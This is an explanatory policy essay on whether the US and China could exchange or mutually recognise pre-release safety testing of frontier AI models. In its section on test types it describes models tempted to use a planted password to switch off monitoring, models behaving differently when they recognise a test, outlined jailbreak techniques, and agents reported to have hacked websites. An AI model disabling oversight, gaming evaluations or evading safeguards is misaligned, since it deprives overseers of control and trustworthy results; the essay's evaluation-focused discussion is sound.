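# Mutual recognition and sharing of frontier AI safety testing between rival powers

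## What is tested before release, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it. Developers do most of this work themselves, but in the last few years some governments have set up bodies that do it too. Under mutual recognition, each of two states would accept the other's test results instead of running its own tests.

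The United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest models, have no publicly known arrangement of that kind. They set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026, and in a speech on 10 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release. A government can tell the other side how it tests while trusting that side very little. Accepting a result takes more trust, because the government lets a model onto its own market, or stops worrying about it, based on a test that somebody else ran.

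### Three kinds of test

To test whether a model can break into a computer network, a tester might build a copy of a small company's network on isolated machines and plant weaknesses in it. The tester then gives the model an ordinary user's account, some hacking tools and a goal, such as reading a file on a protected server. The model issues a command, reads the output, and issues the next command. The tester records how far the model gets and repeats the test many times, because the same model may succeed on one run and fail on another.

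The result of a test for dangerous abilities depends heavily on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and extra training a tester uses to bring out the most a model can do. A low score may mean that the model is harmless or that the tester did not try very hard. Biological abilities are even harder to test, because testers cannot let a model help make a pathogen to see whether it could. Instead, they ask it to solve laboratory problems and compare its answers with those of specialists, which is only an indirect test of the ability they fear.

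Another kind of test checks how a model behaves when unsupervised. The tester gives the model a dull task that takes hours, such as repairing a faulty program, and leaves a forbidden short cut within reach, such as a password in a stray file that would let it switch off the monitoring or get onto the open internet. Nobody tells the model to use the password, and the tester reads the logs afterwards to see whether it did. Real incidents also give grounds for concern. AFP's preview of the November talks, published in The Straits Times as *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, recalls that the American developer OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The test's weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises the scenario as staged may leave the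 password alone there but use one elsewhere.

Testers also check the safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that should stop people from misusing a model. They write harmful requests that the model should refuse, then try to get them answered by rewording them, splitting one request into several innocent-looking ones, posing as a licensed researcher, or using a program to search for phrasings that get through. The refusal rate alone can be misleading. If a model refuses 99 attempts in 100, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A useful report therefore gives the time and skill it took to break the safeguards as well as the refusal rate.

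Passing one kind of test is no substitute for passing another. A model with strong hacking ability and good safeguards might be fit for release through a company's own website, where the company can watch for abuse, but not as a file that anyone can download.

### Open-weight and closed models

That last difference also affects who can test a model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the "weights", the trained numbers (parameters) that determine its behaviour. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders need its permission to test the model in depth.

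A government laboratory that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines as often as it likes, without telling the developer. It can also train the model further to remove its refusals, then measure what it can do without them. An outsider testing a closed model through an ordinary customer account cannot easily tell whether a poor answer reflects a lack of ability or the effect of a filter. To find out, the tester needs a version with the safeguards off, which only the developer can supply. The developer can also see the test questions.

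The advantage of open weights, however, comes only after release. Until then, an open-weight model is stored on its developer's computers, and outsiders have no more access to it than to a closed one. A foreign government that downloads the published model and finds something alarming has learned something useful, but by then the developer cannot recall the copies.

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so American officials can study them without asking anyone. Most leading American models are closed, and Chinese officials who wanted to examine one as thoroughly would have to ask the company and, in practice, probably Washington too.

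### Who tests today

In the United States, developers test their own models, and the government tests some of them if the developers agree. The Commerce Department's testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed its first voluntary agreements in August 2024.

Domino Theory, an online magazine, reports that within hours of taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden-era order that had required developers to disclose safety-test results to the government before releasing a model. The administration changed course after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a model that people can use to exploit security flaws in software. In June 2026, it issued an order creating a voluntary process in which developers may submit a model to the government, which has up to 30 days to test it.

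Two of Domino Theory's criticisms of this order bear directly on any exchange with China. One is that the government does not publish its evaluation method. If American developers and researchers cannot read the method, officials will have to decide whether to let Chinese ones read it. The other is that the process covers only closed models, so it excludes the open Chinese models that American officials complain about most.

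China's testing is compulsory and covers different risks. Domino Theory reports that interim rules from 2023 require every provider to submit its model to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for content-security tests before releasing it to the public. Earlier rules on algorithms and deepfakes required companies to promote "Core Socialist Values", label synthetic content and dispel rumours. Domino Theory says the rules as a whole are largely concerned with fraud, manipulation and the moral and social effects of model outputs. The content-security tests are closest to tests of safeguards, and the forbidden outputs include political ones. A model could pass these tests and still be good at breaking into networks.

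So the two governments' checks are not currently equivalent. The American check is voluntary and applies an unpublished method to closed models, while the Chinese check is compulsory and covers content. Chinese companies and institutes may well test for dangerous abilities too, but the check required by law before release is about content, and an American official who accepted a pass on it would learn little about what worries Washington.

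### The talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to a Chinese account relayed in Bulgaria by 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*, the delegations exchanged views on technological risks and global governance. The Chinese side offered to coordinate more closely towards a global framework and standards, and objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The account does not mention testing. Domino Theory says that mutual distrust hampered the meeting, and more than two years passed before the next such dialogue.

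The subject returned when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Domino Theory nevertheless reports that the two sides agreed that month to "start talking" about best practices and guardrails for AI. Chinese and American specialists read the result differently. A comment that Fudan University (2026) published ten days later credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, while the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, spoke of the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. At this stage the phrase "best practices" did not appear in any official text, and nobody had publicly linked it to testing.

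Contact between Washington and Beijing increased around the start of September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said he had met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. According to Domino Theory, these principles discourage AI-specific laws except where existing law does not cover something new, so signing them is not an obvious step toward a shared legal duty to test.

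On 20 September Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua carried in China Daily, mentions AI in a single sentence, which reports that the teams held dialogues on the subject without describing what they discussed.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed a few days later, and this time each government published its own text on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two, which nearly match. Both include a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and put the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and "in November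 2026". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also claimed the leaders had agreed to use the new term. Beijing did not adopt it, replying, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, that it "respects the US side's wording".

The two sides could not agree on one name for the technology, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what counts as a dangerous result. They did not publicly try to, since neither text's provisions on AI mention testing. An exchange of views is also weaker than an exchange of methods because it does not require either side to share documents.

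It was unclear what the "next exchange" would be. The Korea Times took it to mean the Trump-Xi meeting due in Shenzhen in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it the "next round" of the dialogue, which implies that the September talks were the first. Yet Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reports that on 8 October a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to the responsible department.

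Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, gave some indication of what Beijing wanted to discuss in November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cited a person involved in the negotiations and set out three directions for the talks. The first was a common classification of AI risks, covering what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. The second was rules for reporting incidents, and the third was a wider framework that would give China a full part and bring in more countries. Testing is not on the list, but the first item is closely related, because testers who disagree about what a major risk is will disagree about what to test for and which score should cause alarm.

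The first public mention of testing came on 10 November, when Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that Washington expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted by AFP. These were prepared remarks, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), so the wording was presumably deliberate. However, the text is only one government's, and "expect" describes a plan. Bessent also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and he made no commitment to slow development. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, argued for cooperation on AI governance at the same event, but he did not take up the offer on testing in the reported part of his remarks.

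Two delegations could meet Bessent's expectation in an afternoon by trading slides on how they choose test questions, how long they let a model work on a task, or how they check that it is really trying. Neither would have to hand over a model, share a score, or change a release decision. Such an exchange may be quite valuable, because a tester who learns a better elicitation method can find dangers that an older method missed. But it would not make either side's results more credible to the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for AFP's preview, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve discussions, but considered an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

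Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which carries the Chinese account from Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout also recorded a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI. Neither report mentions testing. The White House had not released its own readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared the next day, so the American record for those days consists of interviews and press remarks.

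Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, as Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against them. Reuters' account doesn't mention testing practice, which Bessent had raised in New York ten days earlier. Even the military understanding, the more prominent of the two subjects, appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

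Trump's remarks were broader and vaguer. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, reports that he announced "joint guardrails" at the White House on 20 November. The article does not say what the guardrails are. They might include testing before release, but neither government has explained the phrase, so it is too vague to rely on.

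Around 21 November, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had formally confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November. They were preparing for it through the existing trade consultation channels, with He and Bessent as the lead officials, and the teams had held several rounds of contact about the agenda and who would attend. UDN named no topics. Three days before the planned date, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed discussing what developers must do before they release a system. This is a larger request than Bessent's, because officials can compare methods without requiring developers to follow them, but setting requirements for developers takes some agreement on which tests count.

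## Choosing how far to cooperate

Bessent's exchange of best practices is one of several arrangements open to the two governments, and it requires less of them than most. The table lists six, roughly in order from least to most trust required, though the order could change depending on how officials design each one.

| Level | What each side hands over | What it takes on trust | What it gains | How it can end | Who has done it |
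|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing methods | Test designs, to everyone | Very little, since anyone can try the method | Outside criticism, and safer models abroad if others use the tests | Stop publishing; earlier material stays public | Researchers in many countries |
| Exchanging unpublished methods | Test questions, tools or elicitation techniques, to the other government only | That the other side uses what it shows and keeps what it receives private | Better tests at home | Cancel the next meeting | Allies plan to; the US once gave Moscow nuclear safety designs |
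| Parallel testing of the same open-weight model | Scores and records of test runs | That the other side reports all its runs | A measure of how well the two testers agree | Stop after any round | Allied institutes; no known US-China exercise |
| Exchanging results on closed models | Findings about a model the other side cannot inspect | That the tests happened as described, on the model customers will get | Early warning of dangers in the rival's models | Stop sending results | Allies agreed to share information; no known US-China case |
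| Joint testing, or access for the other side's testers | Test plans, staff and supervised use of a model | That visitors keep to the agreed tests and the host shows the real model | A direct view of how the other side works | Withdraw access; visitors keep what they learned | US and British institutes; US and Soviet nuclear specialists |
| Mutual recognition | The decision to run one's own test | The other side's competence and honesty, for every model covered | Less duplicate testing and faster release abroad | Withdraw, then rebuild any lost testing capacity | Common for ordinary products; no known US-China case for AI |

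### What each level involves

A government can publish its testing methods without a partner, and testers anywhere can then run the tests, find mistakes in them and borrow from them. Some methods already seem to have spread between the United States and China without any official exchange. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that risk evaluations at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, are converging with American and British ones and use some of the same methods. However, publishing a test does not ensure that others will use it. The paper also cites a comparison which found that Chinese laboratories acknowledge tests for dangerous abilities but have not adopted them systematically.

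One side can benefit from publishing its safety work even if the other does not reciprocate. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues this about research on alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) and on keeping models under control. If Chinese developers built American findings into their open-weight models, people everywhere would be using safer models. Publishing a good test could have the same benefit, unless developers used the questions to train their models to pass it.

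Governments can privately share testing methods that they would not publish. The American and British AI safety institutes planned to "build a common approach to AI safety testing and to share their capabilities", according to a British government statement quoted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). They also planned to explore staff exchanges. Rivals have done something similar with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a warhead (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Some AI tests are harder to share safely, because a technique that draws a dangerous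 skill out of a model also helps someone who wants to use that skill.

A government that receives an unpublished method can check it by trying it, but cannot easily find out whether the other side uses that method or has held back a better one.

In parallel testing, both governments download the same model, test it separately, and compare scores, so each side has its own check. If the scores differ, the testers may have used different methods or put in different amounts of effort, or one of them may be lying. Because both have the model, they can run each other's tests to look for the cause.

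The model would quite likely be Chinese, since most leading American ones are closed. Beijing might therefore object that the exercise exposes only its own companies to criticism. In a commentary quoted by the Center for American Progress, the state broadcaster CCTV has already demanded that Washington "first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies". Including an American open-weight model would partly address this objection, though the most capable American models would still be left out of the comparison.

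Governments could also exchange results on closed models, but the receiving government could not repeat the tests. Suppose CAISI told Beijing that an American model had failed to break into a simulated network. Chinese officials would have to take on trust that CAISI had tried hard to make the model succeed and that the company was releasing the same version. They would have better reason to believe a report that the model had succeeded, because an American agency has little to gain by exaggerating the dangers of an American product. But such a report might also point to an ability that the recipient would like to copy, so governments may be least willing to share the most credible results.

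In joint testing, the two sides plan and run one exercise together. They could do this with an open-weight model without exposing a company's secrets. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, proposed joint exercises in which researchers deliberately probe advanced models for misuse. He suggested running them under academic or multilateral frameworks with strict protection for intellectual property.

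Giving Chinese testers access to a leading American model would be much harder. Anthropic included no Chinese institutions when it shared Claude Mythos with selected organisations to help them strengthen their defences, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to restrict foreign access to the model. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution article, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report that as of July only approved American users could have the more capable Mythos 5. They want to keep access off the agenda altogether.

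The Open Skies Treaty suggests how access might work if the politics changed. It let members fly unarmed aircraft carrying agreed sensors over one another's territory. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply one of its own. A country hosting AI testers could likewise inspect their software and supply the computers, although the testers would then have to worry about what those computers were really running. Such access can also end, as it did when the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

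Under mutual recognition, a government gives up the chance to catch the other side's mistakes with its own test. It can withdraw from the agreement quickly, but if it has dismissed its testers, it will have to rebuild the team. A cautious government would keep some testing capacity while accepting foreign results, and so would save less money than recognition appears to offer.

Recognizing a test result is also useful only if some decision depends on that result. The American process is formally voluntary, although the Center for American Progress calls it a secret, "de facto licensing system". If Washington accepted a Chinese test result, it is unclear which American requirement a Chinese company would be excused from. If Beijing accepted an American result, it might have to excuse a foreign model from tests that include political content, which it seems very unlikely to do. Any agreement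 would probably have to cover only a few dangerous abilities and leave each country's other rules unchanged.

### Acting separately or together

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two forms of cooperation, coordination and collaboration, though they note that scholars do not agree on the terms. In coordination, the parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals in parallel. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions for AI without undertaking a joint project. In collaboration, the parties work together on shared goals, and the paper cites a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British institutes.

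Publishing methods is coordination if governments do it towards an agreed goal, and independent action otherwise. Exchanges of methods and results are mostly coordination, because each side uses what it learns as it likes. Parallel testing begins as coordination and becomes collaboration when the testers work together to explain why their results differ, while joint testing is collaboration from the start.

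Mutual recognition is harder to classify. The daily work is coordination, since each state could test its own companies' models without meeting the other's testers. Yet each state relies on the other more than it would in any joint exercise, so working apart can require more trust than working together. The danger in a joint exercise comes from contact, because a visitor might steal information or, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, plant a backdoor in shared infrastructure. Under mutual recognition, the danger is that one state tests a model badly and the other doesn't notice.

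### The World Internet Conference's proposal

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, recommends taking several of these levels in order. It says participants should "begin with methodological exchange and joint evaluations" and then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results".

Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the programme behind it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writing group came from Zeng's two institutions, the conference and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. The longer list of experts and contributors includes Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and several European researchers, but no American AI developer or government agency.

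According to an explanatory note, the findings do not represent the position of any individual, institution or country, so the report binds no government. The recommendation is addressed to "actors" in general and includes no specific plan for the United States and China. The report is still useful evidence that people close to Chinese institutions and companies can openly discuss recognition as a long-term goal.

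The reason given for starting with methods is that testers can reach different conclusions about the same model if they classify risks differently or set different tasks. The World Internet Conference therefore wants testers to state their test conditions and the limits of their findings. It also wants them to distinguish a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. This distinction matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

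The report's survey of 24 countries, including the United States and China, gives another reason to go slowly. As of August 2026, fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, so many governments could not yet produce results worth recognising, even with a diplomatic agreement in place. But "gradually explore" leaves most of the difficult choices open. The report does not specify how closely two testers' results must agree, or for how long, before either accepts the other's.

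### Limits on development or practical exchange

Some Americans want the talks to produce commitments. In September 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). The Center for American Progress wanted the two sides to discuss slowing development and to set up a working group on how each uses testing and restrictions. The group would also explore a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, but Washington would consult its allies before considering any joint mechanism. On 8 September Bessent had already dismissed a pause, saying the Chinese would not stop.

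MacCarthy and Schonander count Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, among those who want the talks to constrain development. But in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, McGuire treats constraints as a later goal. He calls an effective agreement "unattainable" while China thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He puts China eight months behind the United States and argues that tighter chip export controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing might then accept limits on its own models to limit much stronger American ones.

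For now, McGuire wants a dialogue limited to safety, with export controls off the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander want that too but, unlike him, don't think safety talks should serve to hold back Chinese capabilities. They propose regular meetings between technical experts to share testing protocols and ways of reducing risk, without bargaining over concessions. Once the two sides have rebuilt some trust, they might discuss red lines and release restrictions.

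McGuire's plan is unlikely to lead to mutual recognition. He expects China to have "little leverage" in the negotiations he hopes for. With so little leverage, China might have to admit American inspectors but would struggle to get American test results in return. The likely result would be one-sided inspection, which might make Chinese models safer but would give Beijing no way to check American ones.

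In May the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) recommended a more modest start, in which the two countries first discuss how to test models for extreme risks, since the tests in both are new and mostly unstandardised. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI there, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel", meaning that each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) treats binding agreements as a bonus and argues that the talks do not require trust. He thinks American experts can judge from a serious technical conversation whether their counterparts understand a risk and have worked on it, even if they cannot verify what those counterparts will do next.

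A shared understanding of the danger would be enough for an exchange of methods and might justify a parallel test. Mutual recognition would require more, because a tester who understands a danger can still hide a bad result.

Bessent's New York speech is closer to this modest view than to Cantwell's. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The idea also has support in China. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

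The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, also supports talks but opposes signing any agreement. It worries that states which keep an agreement lose ground to those that leave or cheat. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* gives two examples. Japan withdrew from the naval treaty system in 1934 after other powers had spent years planning around its limits on warships. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge weapons programme.

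The Soviet example is the more serious warning for mutual recognition, because a state could submit a weak or well-behaved version of a model for testing and keep the dangerous one for itself. The naval example applies less well, because recognition does not limit what either country may build. If China withdrew, the United States might have too few testers, but its developers would not have fallen behind by keeping the agreement.

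A harsher objection is that any exchange helps the rival. McGuire comes close to saying this when he writes that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a chance to obtain technology. His evidence is the 2024 meeting in Geneva, where American technical experts described shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. That is good evidence that the meeting achieved little, but it doesn't show that China obtained anything useful.

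ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes another camp, which thinks Beijing will concede very little and benefits from long negotiations because they delay changes it dislikes. So far, talks have not stopped Washington from acting. The Straits Times reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, between Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit.

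Helping a rival can also be worthwhile if it makes the rival's models safer. Sheehan argues that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can calculate such percentages reliably today, but officials should still weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability for each item on an agenda. By that test, comparing scores on a published Chinese model, which gives away little, would be better than giving China an unpublished technique for getting more out of a model. If officials considered a technical exchange too risky, they could discuss their broader approaches to testing instead.

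### Whether the levels must come in order

Some of the levels depend on others. A government cannot judge a foreign result without knowing how the tester reached it, so mutual recognition requires published or exchanged methods. It also requires some evidence that the tester is competent, and parallel tests on an open-weight model are probably the easiest way to get that evidence.

The order of the remaining steps is flexible. The American and British institutes planned a common approach and at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model in the same arrangement, according to the statement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The World Internet Conference also puts joint evaluations at the beginning. Two rivals could run parallel tests before exchanging unpublished methods, then use the differences in their scores to decide which methods to discuss.

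One country could recognise another's test results without requiring recognition in return. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes an American safety certificate for all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, with cloud providers and model-sharing sites refusing to host any that fail. China might copy the system or "piggy-back" on it. Beijing could in principle piggy-back without giving Washington any test results, but relying on a rival's certificate would be politically awkward and would still require access to the method behind it. The article suggests starting with an exchange of information about risks and how to assess them.

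Politics may also move faster than a gradual plan allows. McGuire points out that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the two governments agreed on a hotline and a limited test ban within nine months of it. A severe AI accident might have a similar effect. But the test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side had ways to detect on its own, whereas neither rival can observe the other's closed AI models from a distance. If an accident frightened leaders into accepting each other's test results, they would still need testers who had already compared their methods and scores and could tell them how far to rely on the results.

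## Finding bodies that can both test and commit

In both countries, the people who could compare tests cannot commit their governments, and most officials who can make commitments do not know how to test a model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a paper written after the American order of June 2026, calls this the "expertise-authority gap". It divides the work of governing frontier models into five functions: evaluating models, reviewing them for national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy, and getting political approval. No agency in either country performs all five.

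The paper argues that this may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust, and its main evidence is the Geneva dialogue of May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The channel lapsed when Trump took office, which the paper attributes mainly to its being staffed by generalists. That explanation is only partly convincing, since Trump reversed much of Biden's AI policy anyway. According to McGuire, the Americans also did bring technical experts to Geneva, but those experts had only diplomats to talk to.

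The gap matters more when a government accepts a foreign test result than when two teams of testers exchange methods. The government needs somebody who can act on the result, but the testers don't need power over any model's release.

### The American side

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the obvious American tester to involve. Its official name has changed again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, though the older abbreviation still appears on the same web page. Apart from "SI" in place of "AI", its duties match the list that the department published in June 2025, when it removed "safety" from the centre's name, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*.

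CAISI leads unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let it evaluate advanced models. According to Asia Society, CAISI has more testing expertise than any other part of the government and is the only agency in regular contact with the leading developers. But CAISI can only make recommendations.

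Some of its other duties make it an awkward partner for China. It assesses the systems of "adversaries", including for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and works to ensure American dominance of international standards. Chinese institutes would be sharing their methods with an office that looks for malicious features in Chinese models.

CAISI also has very little money. Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, puts its budget at $15 million a year, while Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives $10 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, according to Lee and Hedlin, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers only one. Lee and Hedlin also say it is unclear whether any American agency would have enough computing power to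 run its own tests.

The centre has had three heads since April 2026. The White House forced out Collin Burns after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. Officials reportedly ordered the pause in June, but NIST's page lists an assessment of a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the pause either began later or had exceptions.

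In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the centre might gain influence and funding. Both could happen. The move would bring the testers closer to decision-makers, but it would also give Beijing more reason to suspect that politics had shaped a result.

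Other agencies do the most sensitive testing. Under the June order, national security agencies work with CAISI on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The government uses it to decide which models it wants to examine before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and defends government networks, has strong technical skills and more political weight than CAISI. But Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the early rounds of talks with China, and Beijing would probably be wary of one with an offensive cyber mission.

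The Energy Department has relevant experience too. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction might be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, because neither government wants others to gain such abilities. Secrecy would limit what these testers could contribute, but they might be able to discuss filters. They developed one for nuclear questions with Anthropic, and its method is already being shared with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

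None of these agencies has the formal power to stop a company from releasing a model at home. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance. Export controls can keep foreigners from accessing a model, but they don't give the agencies power over its domestic release.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November, the day of Bessent's speech, would change this by requiring developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. The bill would combine expertise and authority in one agency. Because that agency is an intelligence agency, however, the bill might solve the problem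 within the US but make it harder to find an American partner for China.

Diplomatic authority currently lies with the Treasury. Trump put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations that led to the AI dialogue. But the Treasury has not traditionally been important in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

The Super Intelligence Force may eventually settle which agency does what. Trump created this White House group in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations. It covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The Force is not a regulator, as Lee and Hedlin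 note, so other bodies would have to carry out its advice. Until they do, Bessent can promise an exchange of testing methods without knowing which agency will be responsible for it in the spring.

### The Chinese side

China's official counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, traces its origins to the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Several Chinese experts wanted an equivalent. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, without specifying which risks it should cover, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. Some even set up websites on which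 they claimed to represent it.

The government avoided choosing between them. CnAISDA, launched in Paris in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions. They include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, institutes linked to Tsinghua University, and two bodies under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and a centre for industrial development. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been its main spokeswoman.

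CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. Fu said the association had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, later confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by the same researchers. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, Chinese developers renewed their voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, although DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was absent. The association has no known power to enforce the commitments.

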